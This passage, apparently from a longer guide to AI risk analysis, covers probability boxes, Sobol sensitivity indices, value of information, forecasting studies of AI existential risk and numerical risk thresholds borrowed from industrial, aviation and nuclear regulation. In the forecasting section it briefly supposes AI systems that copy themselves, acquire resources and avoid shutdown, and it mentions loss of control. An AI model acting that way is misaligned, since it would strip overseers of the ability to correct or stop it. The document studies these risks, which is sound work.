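The developer's 2.1% also depends on the team's decision to treat every order of magnitude between 0.1% and 100% as equally likely for each input, which the evidence did not require. If the team had instead treated every value in that range as equally likely, each input would have averaged 50%, and the mean risk would have been 25% and the median 19%. Both distributions are attempts to express ignorance, but the mean risks they give differ by a factor of 12.

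Probability bounds analysis avoids the choice. The analyst states only what is known about each input and calculates the lowest and highest results consistent with it. The output is a pair of curves called a probability box, or p-box. For every level of risk, one curve gives the smallest possible chance that the true risk is below that level, and the other gives the largest. If the statements about the inputs are correct, the real distribution lies between the curves.

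| What the team assumes | Mean risk | Chance that the risk is 1% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform inputs, independent | 2.1% | 22% |
| Log-uniform inputs, any relationship between them | 0.1% to 7.2% | 0% to 67% |
| Ranges and medians (3.2% each), independent | 0.03% to 27% | 0% to 75% |
| Ranges only | 0.0001% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

In the second row, the team keeps the log-uniform distributions but makes no assumption about how the inputs are related. If one input is always high when the other is low, so that *a* + *b* always equals 3, the risk is always 0.1% and has no chance of reaching 1%. The chance of reaching 1% is highest, at two-thirds, when the inputs are related so that *a* + *b* equals 2 whenever *a* is 2 or less, which makes the risk exactly 1% in those cases. Perfect correlation gives a chance of only 33%. An analyst who simulated only the independent and perfectly correlated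 cases would wrongly conclude that the chance must lie between 22% and 33%.

The third row drops the distributions and keeps only each input's range and median. At the low extreme, each input has a 50% chance of being 0.1% and a 50% chance of being 3.2%. At the high extreme, each has a 50% chance of being 3.2% and a 50% chance of being 100%. The highest possible mean is now 1,000 times the lowest. The last row keeps only the ranges, so its bounds exclude just what the team had already excluded before it started.

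Bounds like these are too wide to settle the developer's decision, but they show how much of the apparent precision of 2.1% comes from the team's assumptions rather than its knowledge. Bounds can settle a decision when the inputs are better known. The team with the museum-sign translator multiplied two upper limits to get a bound of 1 in 100,000 a year, and no choice of distribution within those limits could have raised the risk above that figure.

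If two events have probabilities *p* and *q* and the connection between them is unknown, the chance that both happen is at least the larger of 0 and *p* + *q* − 1, and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If they may be connected, it could be anything from zero to 1%, and the top of that range is 100 times the independent estimate. The chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 2% whatever the connection. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore cause a much larger error when a model estimates the chance that all the safeguards fail than when it estimates the chance that any one does. An analyst with time to study only a few connections should start with those between safeguards that must all fail for the harm to occur.

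## Finding which inputs drive the answer

The developer's mean risk of 2.1% a year depends on two inputs, each of which could be anywhere between 0.1% and 100%, and the team probably can't afford to research both thoroughly. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when each input changes. The team can use it to choose what to study next, and sometimes to learn that no further study is worth the money.

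### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest test, the analyst moves one input across its range while holding the others at central values, then repeats this for each input. The developer's two inputs both have a median of 3.2%. With the second held there, moving the first from 0.1% to 100% raises the risk from 0.003% to 3.2%. Moving the second instead has the same effect, so the test correctly shows that the two matter equally.

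Under the team's own beliefs, there is a one in eight chance that the risk exceeds 3.2%. This happens only when both inputs are fairly high, a combination the test never includes, so the test also makes 3.2% look like the maximum.

When inputs interact, the test can miss an important one. Suppose criminals have to defeat both a filter and a monitoring system, and the team gives each safeguard an independent 10% chance of being useless. The analyst starts from the team's best guess, which is that both work. Assuming that only the filter is useless, the analyst finds no added risk, because the monitoring still catches everyone. Assuming that only the monitoring is useless adds no risk either, because the filter still stops everyone. Neither safeguard seems to matter, although the entire risk comes from the 1% chance that both are useless.

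A one-at-a-time test explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. If a square represents the possible values of two inputs, the test visits only points on a cross through the middle, all of them inside the largest circle that fits in the square. That circle covers 79% of the square. A ball in a cube fills 52% of it, and with ten inputs the figure is 0.25%. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, uses this geometry to argue that a one-at-a-time test of ten inputs leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. He calls this "total blindness" about what the model does (Saltelli 2016). The method is nonetheless the most common practice in the literature, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues judged that 42% of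 the highly cited papers they reviewed did not explore the combinations properly.

### Sobol indices

A better method is to vary all the inputs together and work out how much of the spread in the result each one accounts for. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For a result *Y* and an input *Xᵢ*, the Sobol index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y).

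E[Y | *Xᵢ*] is the mean result for a given value of *Xᵢ*. The index is high if this mean changes a lot with *Xᵢ*.

In the developer's case, once the first input is known, the mean risk is 14.5% of that input. Each input has a variance of 0.0515, so the numerator is 0.145² × 0.0515 ≈ 0.00108. The variance of the risk is 0.0048, so each input has an index of 22%, and together they account for 45% of the variance. The other 55% is interaction, which depends on whether both inputs are high at the same time.

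To include interactions, analysts also calculate a total index, which is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if they knew every input except *Xᵢ*:

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y).

The total index is 78% for each of the developer's inputs. The two total indices add up to more than 100% because each includes the interaction between the inputs. The filter and the monitoring system each have an ordinary index of only 9% but a total index of 91%, so an analyst who calculates both indices will notice the interaction that the one-at-a-time test missed.

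In larger models, a computer estimates the indices by simulation. It fixes one input at a value, draws the others many times, averages the results, and repeats this for other values of that input. The division into shares assumes that the inputs are independent. If they are correlated, the shares need not add up to the total.

### Why the scale changes the ranking

An analyst who works with the logarithm of the risk gets a different answer. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the interaction disappears and each of the developer's two inputs accounts for exactly half of the variance.

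The change of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the team has learned more, and its beliefs are now as follows:

| | 80% likely | 20% likely | Share of variance in the risk | Share of variance in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that criminals get past the safeguards | 50% | 0.005% | 11% | 94% |
| Chance that a catastrophe follows | 1% | 10% | 71% | 6% |

The remaining 18% in the fourth column comes from interaction between the inputs. Learning the first input could change the risk by a factor of 10,000, so it dominates on the logarithmic scale, but most of that change is between small and tiny risks. Learning the second input could move the mean risk by more percentage points, to either 0.4% or 4%, whereas learning the first would leave it at either 1.4% or practically zero.

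The probability scale is the right one for a decision that depends on expected harm, since a fall from 4% to 0.4% prevents far more harm than a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The logarithmic scale helps explain why estimates differ so widely. A team that publishes a ranking of inputs should state which scale it used, because readers can't tell from the ranking.

### What information is worth

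Value of information is the amount by which knowing something would lower the expected loss from a decision. Unlike either kind of index, it takes account of what the developer can do about the risk.

Suppose the developer can buy a safeguard that removes the risk entirely, at a yearly cost equal to 1% of the harm a catastrophe would do. The mean risk is 2.1%, so the expected cost without the safeguard is 2.1% of that harm. The developer should therefore buy the safeguard, which lowers the expected cost to 1%.

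Suppose research could reveal which factor-of-ten band the first input falls in. In the top band, from 10% to 100%, the input has a mean of 0.9 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 39%. Multiplying by the second input's mean of 14.5% gives a risk of 5.7%. The risk in each lower band is a tenth of the risk in the band above.

| Band of the first input | Mean risk | Better choice | Expected cost, as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
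| 10% to 100% | 5.7% | Buy the safeguard | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 0.57% | Do without | 0.57% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.057% | Do without | 0.057% |

The bands are equally likely, so the top one supplies 90% of the overall mean. The expected cost with the research is

(1% + 0.57% + 0.057%) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.54%.

The research is therefore worth 1% − 0.54% = 0.46% of the harm. If the developer values the harm at $10 billion, it should pay up to $46 million for a year's use of the answer.

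Finding the second input's band as well would add only 0.15%, although finding it alone would be worth as much as finding the first alone. Knowing both inputs exactly would be worth at most 0.66%. A team that adds up the studies' separate values will spend too much.

The value also depends heavily on how reliable the research is. Suppose the study identifies the right band 80% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. After a middle-band result, there is still a 10% chance that the top band is correct, which keeps the mean risk just above 1%. The developer would then buy the safeguard after two of the three possible findings, and the study would be worth only 0.11%, a quarter of the value of a perfect one.

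Learning which band is correct can be worth nothing. Whichever band was correct, the developer would go without the safeguard if it cost 10% of the harm and buy it if it cost 0.01%. The Sobol indices would be the same in all these cases, so a high index is not in itself a reason to pay for research.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Analysts can similarly ask people who disagree which facts would bring their estimates closer together if both sides learned them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

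The institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

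The sceptics' median estimate began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate questions and tested the most promising, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much, on average, learning the answer would change each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. They also call this "value of information", although it measures changes in belief and involves no decision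 or cost. They used a logarithmic scale because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Several popular topics were uninformative. The median person in either group would not change their estimate on learning whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year or whether the government had made developers test their systems. The most informative question for each group was whether people whose judgement it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted AI alignment researchers.

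The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. For a typical pair of opponents, it went like this:

| | Estimate now | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Estimate if they do | Estimate if they do not |
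|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Concerned participant | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The pair's forecasts are 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to about 30 points if evaluators found the abilities and narrow to about 19 if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues put the probability of finding them at about 22%, a compromise between the pair's two estimates, which makes the expected gap roughly one point smaller than the current one. On their logarithmic measure, answering the question closes 5.35% of the disagreement.

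Even that modest figure depends on the compromise. Nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, or they would already have moved it. The expected change in the gap is therefore zero if the concerned participant's 31.5% is right, but a fall of 1.8 points if the sceptic's 15% is right. The expected convergence comes from the sceptic's belief that the concerned participant expects too much of AI.

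Longer-range expectations seem to explain more of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so that input accounts for almost none of the gap. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, the median probability was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants.

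Participants estimated the risk given only one surprising answer at a time, so the 5% figure is not a limit on what evidence could achieve. Two answers together might persuade someone whom neither would persuade alone. With only 22 participants, many of the rankings could also be due to chance.

The results can mislead if read as advice on what to do, because participants mostly treated each event as a sign of what kind of world they were in. Someone who believes that strict AI laws reduce the risk might still raise their estimate on learning that governments had passed them, because it would suggest that something alarming had happened first.

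### Conditional trees

The institute also looked for better forecasting questions. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network of such questions, whose branches show how each answer changes the probability of the final outcome. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues built theirs from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that would substantially change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The interviews produced 75 questions.

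Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative. The most informative question of all was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet with an ineffectual response. Knowing the answer would be 6.3% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question. Questions about concrete harms made up 20% of those from the interviews and 7% of those on the platforms.

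The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, since people who write questions for forecasting platforms are not usually trying to predict extinction. The raters were also few and mostly sceptical, and they were guessing how they would react to future news. We will learn whether they change their minds as predicted only as the answers come in. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that many of the most closely watched indicators provide little information about catastrophic risk. The main drawback is the labour of interviewing experts and writing precise questions. To reduce it, McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions from each.

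### Inputs missing from the model

A sensitivity analysis ranks only the inputs in the model, over the ranges the analyst chose. Saltelli's example is the model for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had 286 sub-models and relied on the assumption that water would take a very long time to seep through the rock to the waste. Later evidence suggested that a key figure might be too low by a factor of about 10,000. A sensitivity analysis can't reveal such an error if the range it tests excludes the true value.

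AI risk models are especially likely to have gaps of this kind. Touzet and colleagues observe that analysts often choose to quantify what they can measure, which favours test scores over attackers' behaviour. Disagreement can also be hard to capture. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so a shared list of questions may leave out the one that matters most to one of them.

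An omission can also distort the value of information. Suppose the developer has overlooked a route to catastrophe that adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk in every band, and that the safeguard would block this route too. The middle band's risk is then 1.07% instead of 0.57%, so the developer should buy the safeguard there as well. Knowing the band would be worth 0.15% of the harm, not the 0.46% the developer calculated. The developer would overpay for the research and then wrongly decline the safeguard if the risk turned out to be in the middle band.

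Analysts can at least test the doubts they already have about the model's structure. They can give each possible structure a probability, as Barrett and Baum suggested for their "AND/OR?" gate, and calculate a sensitivity index for the choice of structure as they would for any other input. If that choice ranks near the top, settling the structure is more urgent than refining the numbers. To find an omission that nobody on the team suspects, they need outside critics, because the model has no input for it that they could vary.

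## Setting a tolerable level of risk

The developer has so far compared its risk with an invented threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A real developer or regulator has to choose and defend such a threshold. Industries where one accident can kill many people have set limits for decades, but those limits differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody designed them for a catastrophe that could kill millions.

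### Britain's three bands

The best-known scheme comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three bands. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. A tolerable risk lies between the two, and people put up with it for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it reviews it regularly and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

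ALARP means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. A safeguard that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP may still require it. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major chemical hazards, adds that this judgement should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. Critics find the principle vague and say it holds back innovation.

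HSE sets the upper limit on a person's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits rarely decide a case. British construction workers had a risk of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000, far below the limit for workers. The public's risk from gas in the home was 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable, yet HSE took firm action because careless landlords were putting tenants in danger. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three bands.

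A limit on individual risk does little to limit the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for a single major industrial site, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The figure therefore reflects a political judgement about one place. Its legal force is also limited, because HSE's policy, as described in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, is not to enforce reductions in risks that are a concern only because many people could die at once.

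### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators limit equipment failures rather than deaths. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. That is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

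According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour was derived from accident records, which suggested a target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight-hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be fatal, and allowed each a hundredth of the total. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, and an aircraft that only just met it for all 100 could crash 100 times as often, or once in 10 million flight-hours. Since 2024, the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) has also defined "extremely improbable" in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type.

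Nuclear regulators limit the probability of several stages of an accident. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) gives the American limits as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large release of radiation. The French limits are 10 and 100 times stricter, respectively.

Some regulators also set a limit for every possible number of deaths. They plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people against *N* and draw a line that the resulting curve must stay below. This is the same kind of risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick described. The slope of the line reflects the regulator's attitude to large accidents. On a proportional line, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The Dutch nuclear rule is steeper. It limits accidents that kill at least 10 people to a yearly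 frequency of 1 in 100,000, and accidents that kill ten times as many must be 100 times rarer.

These choices lead to very different limits. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the frequency that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Under the British limit for transporting dangerous substances, such an accident is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, which happens to match the software developer's threshold. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter, so a developer that borrows a limit from another industry can find one to support almost any conclusion.

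### Extending the limits to a global catastrophe

HSE's criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year amounts to 0.01 expected deaths a year. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be suitable even for dam bursts, so extending it to AI is a thought experiment. If the expected deaths stay at 0.01 a year, the limit on the frequency of an event that kills *N* people is 0.01 ÷ *N* a year. The table compares this limit with the Dutch rule.

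| Deaths | British criterion, extended in proportion | Dutch nuclear rule, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

No analysis could show that an AI system meets the limits in the bottom row. To confirm a rate below 1 in 800 billion a year with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 2.4 trillion years without a catastrophe, more than 170 times the age of the universe. Aviation regulators don't have this problem because an aircraft type that flies 10 million hours a year provides evidence about the overall target every year.

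A model cannot replace the missing record. Twelve independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would reduce the risk to 1 in a trillion, just within the British limit. But if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that some shared weakness defeated all twelve, the risk would be 800 times the limit. The analysis could also be wrong. If a serious flaw meant that the true risk was 0.1% a year, the chance of such a flaw would have to be below 1 in 800 million to meet the limit. The corrected estimate for the Brookhaven collider, less than 1 in a trillion, would meet the British limit, but not after any realistic allowance for another mistake.

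A regulator who demanded proof at this level would therefore get numbers that rest almost entirely on assumptions. Zamalloa-Chion warns against both "clever arguments from AI labs" for a 1 in 10 billion chance of doom and rules that call for fake low probabilities.

One response is to prohibit any activity whose developer cannot show that it meets the limit. This is consistent, but it would rule out every technology with even a far-fetched route to human extinction. It would also make most of the debate about the size of AI risk irrelevant. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 64,000 a year. That is more than 12 million times the extended British limit, so sceptics and worried experts would both have to call the risk intolerable.

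Another response is to question the extension itself, because HSE's criteria conflict at this scale. If everyone on Earth faced a 1 in a million yearly risk of dying in the same catastrophe, each person's risk would only just reach the tolerable band, but the chance of extinction would be 800,000 times the extended limit for 8 billion deaths. If each person's risk were 1 in 10,000, HSE's limit for members of the public, the chance of extinction would be 80 million times the extended limit. Existing practice does not settle which criterion should take priority when the same event threatens everyone, so a limit for extinction has to be decided afresh.

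Regulators can still use numerical limits for smaller harms and for the steps that lead to larger ones. A careful model can just barely check a limit on events with 1,000 deaths, and a test can check a limit on how often users get past a safeguard. For the largest catastrophes, a regulator can require developers to keep reducing the risk, as under ALARP, and to justify their decisions in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that a safety case should cover the system's whole life, and that safety cases for AI have concentrated too much on the moment of release. Aircraft, by comparison, are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence.

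### Turning a risk limit into a test

Most AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, without saying how much risk they would accept. Koessler and colleagues think companies should also set risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Tests of ability are more reliable, but an ability may be harmless if criminals cannot access the model or if society has good defences. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which abilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. They think risk estimates should inform the company's decisions but not settle them until estimation methods improve.

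The blackout example shows how this could work. Its event tree gave a yearly risk of 20% × 50% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%, where the 10% was the chance that criminals could take over a grid. With the other figures unchanged, the risk would equal the developer's threshold of 0.01% if that chance were 0.5%. Experts would then judge which test results correspond to a 0.5% chance of a takeover, and those results would become the capability threshold.

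*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a matching target for safeguards. The developer sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time, and turns it into pairs of measurable indicators, one for the danger and one for the protection. If tests show that a model gives criminals a 10% chance of taking over a grid, the chance that they get past both the safeguards and the monitoring must fall from 10% a year to 0.5%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the level of protection determine the third.

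A capability threshold is only as reliable as the risk model used to set it. If the chance that the operators fail to restore power in time is 2% instead of 20%, the threshold moves from a 0.5% chance of a takeover to 5%. Where to set the threshold is as uncertain as the risk estimate, even though the threshold looks firmer because testers can see whether an AI model has crossed it.

Campos and colleagues also allow a tolerance that puts a numerical probability on a harm described in words. Their example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If used as an actual limit, this would be very loose, and it would treat a brief local power cut the same as a national blackout.

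Participants in a meeting at Oxford were more cautious about numbers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers use numerical estimates where they can. Cybersecurity is a promising case because organisations already report many attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where estimates are too uncertain, as with loss of control, developers should choose representative scenarios instead. The full scenario would define the highest tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones. If even that is impossible, developers should base the tiers on capabilities.

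Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, take the broadest view of what counts as intolerable, including severe discrimination, economic loss and unwelcome changes to society's values as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend wide safety margins and comparison with a suitable base case, and they prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones after a disaster. They offer a template for companies and governments but do not draw the red lines themselves. Their wide scope covers gradual harms that a death count would miss, but it makes a common scale much harder to find because there is no agreed way to weigh deaths against damage to democracy.

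### What a threshold has to specify

A yearly risk limit such as "1 in 10,000" is incomplete without a definition of what it covers. If it covers each model separately and 100 models are in use, each just under the limit, the industry's yearly risk is about 1%. To keep the whole industry at 1 in 10,000, a regulator must hold each of those models to 1 in a million, or divide the total unevenly and decide how much to reserve for newcomers. Caputo and colleagues point out that most discussion concerns one company at a time, although society accepts the risk from all the companies together.

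Scenarios raise the same problem. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If each scenario had a separate limit, an AI developer could bring any scenario under its limit by splitting it into smaller ones.

The period that a limit covers also matters. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per release allows a developer with 12 releases a year to create a risk of about 0.12% a year. A yearly limit avoids this, and Koessler and colleagues note that it fits the business cycle, but it can miss slow harms. For example, a group that uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years. A developer also cannot withdraw a model it has published for download, so the assessment of such a model should cover the whole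 time that copies will remain useful.

For cyberattacks and other harms that exist without AI, the threshold can apply to the total risk or to the part that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the added risk, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose the limit on added annual risk is 0.01 percentage points, and each new model adds 0.009 points to the risk from the models already available. Every release would pass, but after 20 releases the total would have risen by 0.18 points, or 18 times the limit. If companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others. Measuring from a fixed baseline without advanced AI would keep risk from building up this way, but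 it would hold a company responsible for dangers it may be unable to reduce.

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that regulators should ultimately set the tolerable level of risk. Companies receive much of the benefit from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the risk. A company that both sets the limit and estimates the risk can adjust either one to get the answer it wants. Setting the limit in advance prevents the company from adjusting it later, but increases the temptation to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps of a scenario, so that none of them can easily tell which answer would put the total below the limit.

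Regulators have a weaker claim to decide how much risk is tolerable when the harm crosses borders. British ministers could judge the risk at Canvey Island because the people living nearby were British. An AI model released in California could contribute to deaths anywhere, and most of the people at risk have no vote there.

### Weighing economic growth against extinction

Regulators have mostly set risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept or by copying other industries. They can instead weigh an activity's benefits against its harms. Maritime regulators have tried this, using company revenue to measure benefit and a ratio of benefit to deaths borrowed from aviation. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would capture what AI contributes to science.

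The economist Charles Jones has modeled the comparison for society as a whole. In the simplest version, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. A year of life is initially worth six times a person's annual consumption.

Another year of AI gives people 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, the gain exceeds the loss as long as

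10% > 1% × *v*,

so society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how much extra consumption adds to well-being. The table compares two functions that give the same starting value of 6, with *c* as consumption relative to today.

| | Utility = 6 + ln *c* | Utility = 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life (*v*) | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
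| Consumption when society should stop | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of using AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4.4% |

With the first function, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With the second, well-being has a ceiling, and people with comfortable lives soon have more to lose than to gain. Under both functions, the value of a year of life begins at six, so society should not use AI at all if the yearly risk is above 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

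Longer lives can justify a larger risk than higher incomes can. Suppose AI would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, and people discount future years by 1% a year. The value of their remaining lives is then proportional to 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 without AI and 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01) ≈ 67 with it. They should therefore accept a one-off risk of extinction of up to 1 − 50/67 ≈ 25%, even if AI doesn't raise their incomes.

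These results count only people alive today. If the lives of future generations also matter, extinction is a far greater loss and the acceptable risk is lower. The model also assumes that society knows the yearly risk and can switch AI off without losing the gains, and both assumptions are doubtful. Its figures are therefore poor candidates for a threshold. But they show that acceptable risks of 4% and 33% can follow from the same facts about AI. Both are more than 30 billion times the yearly limit obtained by extending the Canvey Island criterion.

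Few people outside economics defend risks that high. Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluation group METR, said she would expect the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation (*‘You should freak out’*, The Irish Times, March 2026). A government could test this prediction about public opinion by asking people before it sets a limit.

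### What developers and laws say

Companies have so far avoided stating how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

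The scores for defining a risk tolerance were lower still. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None of the 12 policies combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI classed a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated how likely such an event would have to be before it would stop. Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned AI, calling them exploratory.

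Some policies also allowed the baseline to drift in the way described above. Anthropic's policy at that time said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause.

The ratings cover companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices. SaferAI also took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, so a company that rejects that approach will score badly. But the finding that the policies lack numerical tolerances does not depend on the scoring, because anyone can check the policies for them.

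Anthropic's risk reports on particular models express their conclusions in verbal levels such as "very low". A reader cannot tell whether that means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and only the second would meet the software developer's threshold. Verbal levels may fairly reflect how little the assessors know, but a company could still publish the range of probabilities it means by each phrase, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their bands.

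The European Union's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require developers to analyse severe risks and write safety frameworks, but let them choose what probability is acceptable. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to keep it below 1 in 10,000. A law requiring a minimum level of precision would remove the advantage of being vague.

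European regulators are at least acquiring the means to question companies' estimates. The European Commission has hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to support its work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times. Their work includes tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. Someone will still have to decide how much risk is tolerable, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the open problems of AI risk management.

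## Deciding when the estimate straddles the threshold

The software developer's estimate of the annual risk has a median of 0.1%, a mean of 2.1% and a 22% chance that the true risk is above 1%. The median and mean both exceed the original threshold of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year. Suppose the limit is 1% a year instead. That is far looser than the limits in other industries, but it makes the decision harder because the limit falls between the median and the mean.

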